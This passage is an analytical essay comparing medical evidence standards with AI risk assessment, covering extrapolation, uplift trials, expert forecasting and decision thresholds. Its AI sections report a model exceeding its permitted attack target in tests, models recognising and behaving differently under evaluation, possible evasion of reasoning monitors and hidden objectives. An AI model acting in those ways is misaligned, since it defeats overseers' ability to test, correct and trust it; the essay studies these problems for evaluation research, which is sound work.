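She has illustrated the point with two nutrition programmes. One, in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, fed and weighed small children and taught their mothers about diet. Severe malnutrition among children aged six to 24 months fell by at least a third. A similar programme in Bangladesh achieved little. Howick and colleagues report that families there often gave the extra food to others in the household. Men did the shopping, and in some homes a mother-in-law decided what the children ate. The programme depended on mothers controlling the food, a supporting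 factor that its planners had overlooked.

When researchers do know the supporting factors, they can correct for them. Let *A* be the treatment, *B* the outcome, *z* a combination of supporting factors, and *Q*(*z*) the share of the target population that has it. Then

effect in the target = Σ *Q*(*z*) × [P(*B* | *A*, *z*) − P(*B* | not-*A*, *z*)],

where the sum runs over every combination. The correction works only if the list of factors is complete enough, each group responds in the same way in both places, and the study included people from every group that matters. No reweighting of the benoxaprofen trials could have revealed what the drug does to people over 65, because the trials contained none.

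### Comparing mechanisms

The simplest approach to extrapolation, which the philosopher Daniel Steel calls "simple induction", is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, Trott points out the strange consequence that extrapolation becomes easier to justify the less we know, because we then know of fewer reasons against it.

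Steel prefers a method he calls comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the process by which the cause produces its effect in the population they can study. They then compare it with the process in the target population, but only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter.

Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce on crops. They cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and nobody could ethically feed them to people to find out which animal is the better guide. So researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first stage of metabolism was similar in all three, but at the next stage mice neutralised the poison very effectively, whereas rats and humans did not. Human cells in a dish also developed the same type of mutation as the cells of living rats. He concludes that the rat is the better model for humans.

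Researchers sometimes need to compare only a late stage of the causal process, because earlier differences matter only if they affect what happens later. But this isn't enough if the cause can also produce the effect without going through that stage.

Any such method faces a problem Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that humans resemble rats in the relevant respects, researchers must study humans, and if they learn enough about humans, they no longer need the rats. Howick and colleagues argue that Steel doesn't escape the circle. The comparisons in the aflatoxin case relied on human data, which in their view made the animal studies redundant.

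This objection goes too far. The human data concerned metabolism and mutations, not tumours, and Howick and colleagues themselves complain that one of the studies used only blood samples. The rat experiments showed that the process ends in cancer. Observational studies had already linked aflatoxins to cancer in people, but other causes might have explained the link. Partial knowledge of the target can therefore make a study of something else more useful without making that study unnecessary.

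### What a comparison can and cannot justify

Howick and colleagues also argue that biologists' knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete, and that a familiar mechanism can behave unexpectedly in a new setting. Findings about mechanisms also need extrapolating, because they usually come from tightly controlled laboratories. In the laboratory, St John's wort, a herbal remedy, stimulates enzymes that help break down about half of all known drugs, including many steroids. Yet in a clinical study it did not lower patients' levels of certain steroid hormones. Knowing why the Bangladesh programme failed might not have rescued it either, because resentful husbands and mothers-in-law might have become abusive if its managers had handed the food directly to mothers.

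Howick had argued against the Russo–Williamson thesis by pointing to similar difficulties. A defender can reply that every kind of causal evidence faces them. The thesis requires evidence of both mechanisms and correlations, and nobody claims that mechanisms alone can show that a result will hold for new patients. Relying on trials alone can fail just as badly. Benoxaprofen had good trial results, but knowledge of the ageing liver would have given warning of the danger to older patients.

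The reply saves the thesis from this argument, but it doesn't show how the two kinds of evidence would work together in practice. According to *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation* (Pérez-González and Iranzo, 2021), statistics from the target population could reveal a hidden mechanism that masks the expected effect. But people extrapolate because they lack those statistics. If they had them, they could study the target directly.

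Pérez-González and Iranzo conclude that knowledge of mechanisms is much more useful for blocking an extrapolation than for justifying one. Researchers can block an extrapolation by finding a single relevant difference between the populations, without understanding everything else. To justify one, they would have to check nearly every stage at which the populations might differ and rule out mechanisms they haven't discovered.

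The record of the International Agency for Research on Cancer mostly fits this asymmetry. The agency found that d-limonene, a compound in citrus peel, caused cancer in male rats through a protein that only male rats have, so it did not extend the result to people. The agency has also successfully extended results from animals to people. For benzo[a]pyrene, a pollutant in smoke, it had no human cancer studies, but it considered the cancer risk to humans established because it had excellent animal studies and strong evidence that the mechanism was the same in people.

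A difference in mechanism can still give false reassurance. In 2000 the agency lowered its rating of DEHP, a chemical that softens plastics, because the tumours it caused in rats and mice seemed to arise in a way not relevant to humans. By 2011 researchers had found other pathways, some relevant to humans, and the agency raised the rating again. On Pérez-González and Iranzo's account, a relevant difference removes one reason to expect the effect in the target, but it is not evidence that the effect is absent.

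Pérez-González and Iranzo also reject the idea that extrapolation always requires evidence of mechanisms. In 2011 NICE recommended different first drugs for high blood pressure according to patients' age and ethnicity. Clarke and colleagues cite this as a success for evidence of mechanisms, which had suggested that the groups might respond differently. Pérez-González and Iranzo answer that researchers used the mechanisms only to choose which groups to compare, and relied on trials to test for a difference. Rough clinical experience could have suggested the same comparison. Their objection is fair, but choosing the right comparison is a large part of the work when thousands are possible.

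### A treatment that keeps changing

A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, but AI systems change faster than researchers can test them. Developers launched four new frontier models while the Active Site trial of laboratory novices was running. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for the length of a study so that every participant gets the same treatment. The results then describe an older model by the time people read them.

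Regulators sometimes approve a changed treatment without a full new trial. Manufacturers change the strains in flu vaccines most years, and regulators don't require proof each time that the new version prevents illness, because it works in the same way as the old one. Developers can't offer the same assurance about a new AI model, which they may have trained on different data with different methods.

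A model's test results may not carry over to its successor, even as a minimum for the danger. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the released product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

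Researchers could partly address this by testing several models in the same trial. According to METR's commentary on the Active Site trial, most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. Researchers could then measure how quickly the effect changes between models and whether rising benchmark scores predict the change. They would still have to extrapolate to later models.

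### From novices to skilled teams

The Active Site trial addressed one threat model, a novice using AI to do laboratory work. Its results might carry over poorly to experts, and the formula above shows how large the error could be. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises the chance of finishing a project by 40 percentage points for people with some laboratory skill and does nothing for anyone else. If 5% of a trial's participants have that skill, the average effect is 0.05 × 40 = 2 points, which a trial with 153 participants would almost certainly miss. In a team whose members all have that skill, the effect would be 40 points.

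The trial's results could also overstate how much a model helps experts, who may already know most of what it would tell them. The transcripts show that many novices failed at an analytical step after the models gave them wrong advice. A trained biologist would have had a better chance of noticing the mistake, which suggests that skill is a supporting factor, at least for that step. But the formula can't give a figure for experts, because the trial studied only novices.

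Someone would have to run a trial on experts, and METR expects this to be substantially harder, according to its commentary. Skilled teams are difficult to recruit. Success is also harder to define when a team is designing something new, because there is no established protocol to score it against. The research could also be dangerous enough to need closer oversight. METR recommends starting pilot studies now.

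### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may be able to tell that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which a drug cannot do. Drug trials have a related problem, because patients know they are in a trial and this can change how they feel and what they report, but blinding deals with much of it.

OpenAI reports that, in its alignment tests, Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But Transformer, a news site that covers AI, reports that mentions of being tested were much more common in Astra's written reasoning than in Sol's. Astra also puts less of its thinking into words than earlier models, so it may recognise tests more often than is visible in its written reasoning. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that Astra's awareness of being tested limited the usefulness of Apollo's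 own tests.

The limit is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose an unsafe model has a probability *r* of recognising a whole test and behaving well throughout it. If it doesn't recognise the test, it misbehaves on each attempt with probability *q*. A safe model never misbehaves. After *n* attempts without misbehaviour, the likelihood ratio in favour of the safe model is

1 / [*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ].

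As *n* grows, the ratio approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it. If *r* is one half, even a million clean attempts favour safety by at most 2 to 1.

However, a model may recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. To find out whether recognition changes its behaviour, researchers need to compare what it does on tasks that are identical except for the cue that reveals the test.

Recognizing a test could also make a model look less capable than it is. Tests of dangerous capabilities often have an obvious and troubling purpose, so a low score may reflect reluctance as well as inability. Reluctance is one possible reason Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than the previous model in Anthropic's trials with experts.

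### Looking inside the model

Knowing how a model works internally could help with this problem, as knowing about metabolism helped with aflatoxins. If the same internal process produced good behaviour in tests and in ordinary use, there would be more reason to expect the behaviour to last. Reading the model's written reasoning gives only an indirect view of that process. In Astra's system card, its published safety documentation, OpenAI says that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning. It bases this mostly on tests in which models were told to try, and concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the written reasoning.

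In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) say outside evaluators should have such techniques. After reviewing 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, they argue that rules on AI increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, but they can't rule out a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a model without one.

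Seth and Sankarapu propose that developers who already let evaluators test models before release should also let them gather three kinds of evidence from inside the model. The first comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to detect something, such as deception, from the network's internal activity. The second comes from activation patching, in which researchers copy internal activity from one run of the model into another and see whether the output changes. The third comes from comparing the network before and after a stage of training.

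In the terms of the Russo–Williamson thesis, a probe provides evidence that some pattern of internal activity is correlated with deception, much as a blood marker is with a disease. Patching is an experiment on the mechanism, because it tests whether changing the activity changes what the model does.

Some of the best results for probes come from experiments cited by Seth and Sankarapu, in which the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and raised false alarms on 1% of honest ones. But if only one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a million answers would contain 100 deceptive ones and produce about 10,000 false alarms. About 99% of the alarms would therefore be false.

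Those figures also come from deception that researchers had staged and could label. To check that a probe works equally well on deception in ordinary use, they would need confirmed examples, but they wanted the probe because such examples are scarce, which is the extrapolator's circle again. AI researchers do have an advantage over biologists because they can record every internal value of the network, both in a test and in real use, and rerun either as often as they like. Outside evaluators usually lack the access to do this.

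Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is not yet mature enough to settle such questions by itself. They propose a pilot, not a legal requirement. The results they cite are mixed. In a blind contest to uncover a model's hidden objectives, teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. But sparse autoencoders, a popular method for breaking a network's activity into recognisable features, have done worse than simple linear probes on practical tasks.

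Seth and Sankarapu also describe a retreat from ambitious interpretability research at leading companies. Google DeepMind, for example, has moved from trying to reverse-engineer its models to more practical aims, although they name Anthropic as a counterexample. If they are right about the limits of both behavioural tests and internal tools, nobody can yet establish that a frontier model has no hidden objectives.

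The tools may still be good enough to show that a test result should not be extrapolated. If activity associated with recognising a test appears during an evaluation but not in ordinary use, and suppressing it makes the model behave worse, then the evaluation is a poor guide to how the model ordinarily behaves. Failing to find such activity would be much weaker evidence that the evaluation is a good guide, because the tools might have missed it.

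### Is the case for mechanisms stronger here?

There is a stronger case for using evidence about mechanisms to extrapolate results than to establish causes. Good enough trials can show that a treatment works in the people studied, even if nobody knows how. But those trials, however large, can't show whether other people share the supporting factors the treatment needs to work, so that has to be learned from other evidence.

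Evidence that a result carries over doesn't have to come from mechanisms. Cartwright allows an exception for studies whose participants are a representative sample of the target population, and Pérez-González and Iranzo point to other kinds of background knowledge. But these alternatives are scarce in AI. Researchers can't sample models that nobody has trained yet, and they have no list of future attackers to recruit from. AI assessors therefore have to rely on mechanisms more than doctors do, even though knowledge of mechanisms is more useful for exposing a bad extrapolation than for supporting a good one.

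A developer who cites a trial of 2025 models to support releasing a new one has to show that nothing relevant has changed. That is harder than the critic's task of identifying one relevant change, such as better advice at the step where many of the trial's novices failed. Such a change would be enough to justify a new trial, but it would not show that the new model is dangerous.

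## What is expert opinion worth where there is no trial and no precedent?

When a new AI model might be dangerous and nobody has run a relevant trial, developers and governments usually ask experts. Experts choose the threat models, set the warning levels and supply most of the probabilities in quantitative risk models. Medicine's evidence hierarchies give such judgements very little weight. In 1979 the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination put expert opinion at the bottom of its hierarchy, and it is still at the bottom of some hierarchies today.

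### Why medicine put experts last

Guyatt's group wrote in *Evidence-Based Medicine* that the new approach placed "a much lower value on authority". The group believed that ordinary doctors could learn to assess research themselves and then check what experts told them. It still valued experience, because senior colleagues know things about questioning and examining patients that no formal study could teach. It thought clinical experience was especially important for the many questions that nobody will ever test properly.

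In the same year, Antman and colleagues published evidence that experts often misjudge treatments. They compared the advice experts gave in 30 years of review articles and textbook chapters on heart attacks with what the pooled results of trials would have shown at the time. According to the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, the experts had failed to recognise that some treatments worked and that others were dangerous.

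This is strong evidence that experts do worse than a systematic reading of existing trials, but we can't infer much from it about how they compare with the alternatives when there are no trials. The group's respect for clinical experience doesn't help much with unprecedented hazards either. An experienced doctor has seen hundreds of patients recover or die, but no AI expert has seen an AI catastrophe. These experts know from experience only how particular parts of a threat model work, such as growing cells or breaking into networks.

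### Is opinion a kind of evidence?

Some methodologists think expert opinion should not be in the hierarchy. Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman (2019), in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, give the example of a surgeon who has operated on 100 men with prostate cancer, none of whom died of it. This is weak evidence because there is no comparison group. If the surgeon concludes from it that the operation works, that conclusion is an opinion. They want guideline panels to collect experts' observations on structured forms before the meeting, grade them like a case series, and let the whole panel draw its own conclusions. They did this for a rare and dangerous clotting disorder, and rated the certainty of the resulting evidence as very low.

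On this view, experts are needed at every level of the hierarchy, because even a trial has to be interpreted. Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2019), in *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, therefore reject the usual distinction between evidence-based and consensus-based guidelines, since the panel has to reach a consensus in both cases. Ponce, Alvarez-Villalobos and colleagues (2017) found that when guidelines cited "expert opinion" as their evidence, they were usually relying on indirect evidence, such as studies of somewhat different patients.

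Many guideline writers have not adopted this view. *The Semmelweis Framework* (Nagavci, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of guideline organisations use expert opinion to make recommendations, mainly when evidence is lacking. Even among organisations that use GRADE, which does not recognise opinion as a separate basis for a recommendation, 42% do so. Nagavci and colleagues propose labelling each recommendation by its basis. Under their scheme, a panel that has only clinical experience, case reports or reasoning from mechanisms may tell doctors to "consider" a treatment but may not recommend it. They developed the scheme on 30 published recommendations and have not yet measured how often different reviewers choose the same label.

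Asking experts for their evidence is good practice, and it would work well in assessing AI risk. Assessors could ask a biologist who says that novices can't culture cells how many novices they have taught and how many failed. But some experts may judge well without being able to explain how, and the only way to check their judgement is to compare their past judgements with what happened.

### Expert agreement in AI safety frameworks

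Medicine's order reappears in AI governance. In AI safety frameworks, companies explain how they will keep catastrophic risks acceptably low. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading these frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. One is credibility, meaning how likely the framework is to work if the company follows it. Graders look for a clear causal pathway from the company's measures to lower risk, empirical evidence for that pathway, and agreement among experts that it is credible.

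Alaga and colleagues call expert opinion "a weaker indicator than empirical evidence" because experts may not reach a consensus, and even a consensus would be weak evidence, since the experts might be biased. They also admit that scientific evidence about AI safety frameworks will often not exist yet, and that findings from other fields may not apply. Graders would then have to rely mostly on the causal pathway and expert opinion. The grading also depends on experts, since two of the three proposed methods are a survey and a Delphi study, in which participants grade, discuss their grades and revise them.

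The ranking is reasonable, but it matters less when the stronger kind of evidence is missing. Later work on risk models keeps the same order. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) rely heavily on expert estimates for now, but expect to need them less as researchers learn to measure each step of a threat model directly.

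### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

The Active Site trial of novices in a laboratory was a rare chance to check experts' judgement about AI and biology. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how many novices would complete the core tasks. The table compares the median forecasts with the rates Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial. The biosecurity experts' medians, not shown separately, fell between those of the other two groups.

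| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Every group expected too many successes and expected AI to help. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest from the actual rates. They may have been thinking of students with a supervisor, but the novices had nobody to ask.

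But the virologists look more accurate on how much AI multiplies success. Their medians imply a ratio of 1.3, very close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks by pooling data from the whole trial (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). This could easily be a coincidence, since there were only 17 virologists and the interval is wide. Still, someone can be right about how much a tool helps with a task even if they misjudge how hard the task is.

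Luck could explain part of the miss. If the true success rate without AI had been 12%, a trial with 76 people would have produced five or fewer successes about 9% of the time, so the median forecast for that group may have been roughly right. But the forecast for the AI group was too high. If the true rate had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million.

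After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose forecasts of the trial had been most accurate, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The forecasters lowered their estimates of what novices could do in a laboratory by much more. This difference makes sense if they thought novices' skill was only one of many things affecting the risk. They also expected AI to become more useful. Their median forecast for success in the AI group was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030.

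### Misses in both directions

Experts have sometimes overestimated what AI can do and sometimes underestimated it. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes an earlier survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Most of them thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

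A tournament that began in 2022 produced similar errors. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts assigned an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters assigned 9.7%. The superforecasters did better than the experts on the laboratory trial but worse on AI progress, so neither group is reliably more accurate.

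As a group, these forecasters underestimated what AI could do on tests and were too confident that it would help people in a laboratory. One wrong forecast can't show whether experts are generally too worried or too relaxed, but it can show which assumption was wrong. Here, the forecasters probably erred in assuming that a model with expert knowledge would make novices much more successful.

In the earlier survey, the median expert also put the yearly risk of a major epidemic caused by humans at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. By the time the institute ran the Active Site survey, AI had matched them, but the median estimate of a very similar risk was still 0.3%. The two surveys asked different people and defined the event slightly differently, so no expert was necessarily inconsistent. But a government that had planned to act when AI passed the test, because experts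 had said the risk would then be five times as high, would have found that a new panel disagreed. People may attach much less importance to a milestone once a model has reached it and little seems to have changed.

### Can anyone estimate the chance of a catastrophe?

These forecasts could at least be checked. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI can't be checked, and that governments should not base policy on them. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

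One way to estimate a risk is to use a reference class, a set of similar past events. Car insurers can do this because they have records of many drivers. For extinction from AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

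Another way to estimate the risk of an unprecedented event is to use a tested theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them work out how often large ones happen and how much damage they would do. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

That leaves the forecaster's personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whom to trust about very rare events. They imagine a perfect forecaster and another who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Both are scored by a standard rule, the logarithm of the probability they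 gave to what happened. If they answer different sets of questions, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster would score higher.

That figure depends heavily on the set-up. Suppose both forecasters answer the same questions, and let *ε* be the lowest probability that the cautious one will give. With true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the original example, the better forecaster's average advantage per question is about *ε*²/4, and the variance of the difference is also about *ε*²/4. The number of questions needed is then

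*n* ≈ 1.645² × (*ε*²/4) / (*ε*²/4)² ≈ 11/*ε*²,

or about 110,000 when *ε* is 1%. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 would be enough. That is still a lot of rare events, but it is not hopeless. The harder problem is that someone who predicts rare floods or bankruptcies well may have no special insight into AI.

The tournament's results support Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. Forecasters who were more accurate on the questions settled so far did not hold consistently different views on long-term risks. The results give less support to Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that governments use forecasts of AI milestones instead, because the tournament's forecasters predicted such milestones poorly.

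The main reply is that a government can't avoid the question by declining to give a number. Suppose a safety rule would cost *C* and remove a share *r* of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost *H*. If the government judges the rule by its expected costs and benefits, it should adopt the rule when the probability *p* of the catastrophe satisfies

*p* > *C* / (*rH*).

If a rule would cost $10 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when that risk is above 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule on cost-benefit grounds is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if no one has written down an estimate. Writing one down at least lets other people challenge it.

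Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government may reject the rule for other reasons. They believe that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their estimates. Someone can hold that principle without any view on the size of the risk. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As a reader pointed out in a comment on the essay, uncertainty applies to both sides. If there is no reliable way to estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about which policies would raise it.

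Their alternative is to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. This is sensible when such policies are enough, but it gives no guidance on measures that would be worthwhile only if the risk were substantial, which are the ones people mostly disagree about.

### Turning benchmark scores into probabilities

Structured elicitation means controlling how experts are asked for estimates, to try to make those estimates better. Murray and colleagues used it on one step of a cyberattack, in which criminals who have already tricked their way into a large company's systems create and install malicious software. Professional forecasters had estimated that this step had a 25% chance of success without AI. Murray and colleagues asked the experts how much an AI model would raise that chance.

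The researchers described the model's ability using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. Each puzzle is rated by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours, and for each one asked for an estimate on the assumption that it was the hardest the model could solve.

The experts worked in two separate groups. They had seven and a half minutes to read about each puzzle and write down an estimate with their reasons, five minutes to discuss it within their group, and two and a half minutes to revise. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and nobody had to agree. The researchers then averaged the revised estimates.

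The experts put the criminals' chance of success at 30% to 35% with the models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. These figures come from very few people. Seven of the 20 experts invited answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the task. Some participants said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had tempted them to raise their estimate each time.

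The discussions had a large effect. One expert's estimate for the easiest puzzle fell from 75% to 30%, probably because the discussion corrected a misreading. But the two groups also drifted towards different views. One group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that puzzles are tidy and isolated, whereas real attacks involve many connected problems, so solving puzzles would help very little. Agreement within a group is therefore weak evidence that the group is right, since its members heard the same arguments.

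The second group's argument is somewhat weaker now that Anthropic's Mythos Preview has completed the simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Readers can see that this result bears on the experts' disagreement because the experts wrote down their reasons, which an average of their estimates alone would have hidden.

Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of the same kind would not help, because the experts disagreed about what solving them meant. They recommend tests closer to real attacks, including uplift trials. A trial could measure how much AI helps people with modest programming skills build a harmless substitute for malicious software, which would directly address the question that divided the two groups. Surveying more experts would mainly show how many hold each view.

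## How much evidence should be required before acting?

A government deciding whether to let a company release its next AI model may have only an untested threat model and a panel of experts who disagree. Doctors often have to act on evidence just as weak. GRADE, the rating scheme for medical evidence, helps them by separating how certain the evidence is from how strongly to recommend acting on it.

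### Strong recommendations from weak evidence

*How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains that a strong recommendation implies that all or almost all fully informed patients would choose the same option, while a weak one implies that most would but a minority with different values would not. *The British Society of Gastroenterology/UK-PBC primary biliary cholangitis treatment and management guidelines* lists four factors that determine a recommendation's strength: the balance of good and bad effects, the quality of the evidence, how much people's values vary, and the cost.

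Weak evidence usually leads to a weak recommendation, because a panel that is unsure of the benefits and harms can seldom be sure which are greater. But the GRADE working group has described five situations in which a panel may make a strong recommendation on evidence of low or very low certainty.

| Situation | Strong recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's life is in danger | For a treatment that might help | Vitamin K for a patient on warfarin who is bleeding in the brain |
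| The benefit is uncertain and the harm or cost is certain | Against the treatment | Whole-body scans to look for cancer in healthy people |
| Two options may work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | For the safer or cheaper one | Antibiotics instead of surgery for an early stomach lymphoma |
| Two options work equally well, and one may be riskier | Against the riskier one | ACE inhibitors for high blood pressure in pregnancy |
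| The treatment might do catastrophic harm | Against the treatment | Testosterone for men at risk of prostate cancer |

Panels depart from the usual rule fairly often. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* cites earlier studies in which between 12% and 50% of recommendations did not match the certainty of the evidence. Some of the reasons fall outside the five situations. *Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines* found panels arguing that a measure was already in wide use and did no harm, as when the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended letting people who plan a pregnancy manage their own folic acid supplements. That argument is sensible for folic acid, but a claim of no harm also needs evidence, since doctors once wrongly thought it harmless to put babies to sleep on their fronts.

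The last row of the table seems to fit AI. Testosterone has well-established benefits, but a panel may still firmly advise against it because of weak evidence of a very serious harm. By the same reasoning, a regulator could oppose the release of a useful model. But a company could cite the second row, because a ban on its model would certainly do some harm and its benefit is uncertain. Which row applies depends on whether the release or the ban counts as the treatment, and GRADE has no rule for deciding that.

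Medicine and AI also differ in who bears the consequences. A patient who takes testosterone gets both the benefit and the risk, so a panel can ask what an informed patient would choose. When a company releases a model, people who never used it may suffer the harm.

### An example with numbers

Comparing the expected costs of each option avoids the question of which one is the treatment. Suppose a developer can release a model freely, release it with safeguards that block dangerous requests, or withhold it for a year. Let *p* be the probability that the model would substantially help attackers. The figures are invented:

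- If the model does help attackers, releasing it freely causes $20 billion of harm on average.
- Safeguards prevent 80% of that harm and cost $200 million, mostly because they refuse some legitimate requests.
- Withholding the model prevents all the harm but costs $2 billion in lost benefits.

The expected cost, in billions of dollars, is 20*p* for a free release, 0.2 + 4*p* for a release with safeguards, and 2 for withholding.

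| Probability that the model helps attackers | Free release | Safeguards | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.20 billion | $0.24 billion | $2 billion |
| 5% | $1 billion | $0.4 billion | $2 billion |
| 50% | $10 billion | $2.2 billion | $2 billion |

Safeguards have the lowest expected loss whenever *p* is between 1.25% and 45%. If one expert put *p* at 2% and another put it at 40%, the evidence would be very uncertain, but both should still firmly recommend safeguards. Better evidence matters only if it could move the estimate across one of these thresholds.

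The thresholds depend on the stakes. If the harm were $200 billion, withholding would become the best option at 4.5% instead of 45%, and the two experts would disagree about what to do. More evidence would then be very valuable.

The same method can be used to calculate how long to wait for that evidence. In the original example, with *p* at 5%, the best option costs $400 million. A perfect test would let the developer release the model freely 95% of the time, at no cost, and withhold it the other 5%, for an average cost of $100 million, so the test is worth at most $300 million. Withholding the model costs about $170 million a month, so the developer should not wait more than about eight weeks for the result. In the Active Site trial of novices, the laboratory sessions took eight weeks, not counting the planning and analysis.

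A developer in this position does better to release the model with safeguards while running the test. That works only if the developer can still tighten the safeguards afterwards, which is impossible once anyone can download the model. In the calculation, a certain loss of $1 billion also counts the same as a 5% chance of losing $20 billion. Many people would pay extra to avoid the risk of the larger loss, especially if the damage were irreversible.

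### Parachutes

People who want to act without a trial often mention parachutes. In a mock systematic review in the *BMJ*, *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, Smith and Pell (2003) looked for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They suggested that the most radical supporters of evidence-based medicine (EBM) should volunteer for a double-blind, placebo-controlled trial.

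In *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft*, an unblinded trial, Yeh and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 23 people to jump from a parked aircraft wearing either a parachute or an empty backpack. The average jump was 0.6 metres, and nobody in either group died or was badly hurt. The people the researchers had approached but not enrolled were mostly passengers on ordinary flights, at an average height of about 9,100 metres.

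The parachute trial's joke is about who agrees to take part. People who believe they need a treatment won't let chance decide whether they get it, so a trial may enrol only people for whom the treatment makes little difference. METR had this trouble when programmers refused to work without AI. Uplift trials are also limited because researchers can only study harmless versions of the dangerous task, much as the parachute trial's participants jumped from a parked aircraft.

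Parachutes, however, are a poor example of acting on weak evidence. Physics and a long record of falls make us almost certain that they work, and we can be that sure of few medical treatments. *Most medical practices are not parachutes* (Hayes et al., 2018) found 35 practices that medical authors had compared to parachutes. Researchers had started randomised trials of 22, and only six of those practices had shown a clear benefit. Anyone who claims that a danger from AI is too obvious to need testing should have to show that the claim rests on knowledge as secure as our knowledge of gravity.

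### Masks

Face masks in the COVID-19 pandemic are a better example, because the evidence really was weak and governments had to decide quickly. In April 2020 Greenhalgh and colleagues argued in *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis* that governments should encourage people to wear them as a precaution. There were few relevant trials, but masks were cheap, and even a small reduction in transmission could save many lives. WHO did not advise governments to encourage masks for the general public until June.

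In *Adapt or die* (2022), Greenhalgh and other colleagues blamed the hierarchy of evidence for such delays. They argued that EBM's methods suit simple questions in stable settings, and that excluding other kinds of study was especially damaging when quick decisions could save lives. They wanted medicine to adopt EBM+, which appraises evidence of mechanisms alongside trials.

Defenders of trials thought the real failure was that so few had been run. Heneghan and Jefferson complained in *Masking lack of evidence with politics* (2020) that the value of masks was still uncertain after two decades of pandemic planning, so opinion and politics filled the gap. Martin and colleagues objected in *Science, society, and policy in the face of uncertainty* (2020) that precautions can themselves cause harm.

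The early evidence in favour of masks came mostly from observational studies. Chu and colleagues (2020), in a review for the WHO, found that people who wore masks had about 85% lower odds of infection. Most of the studies concerned hospital staff and the related diseases SARS and MERS, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

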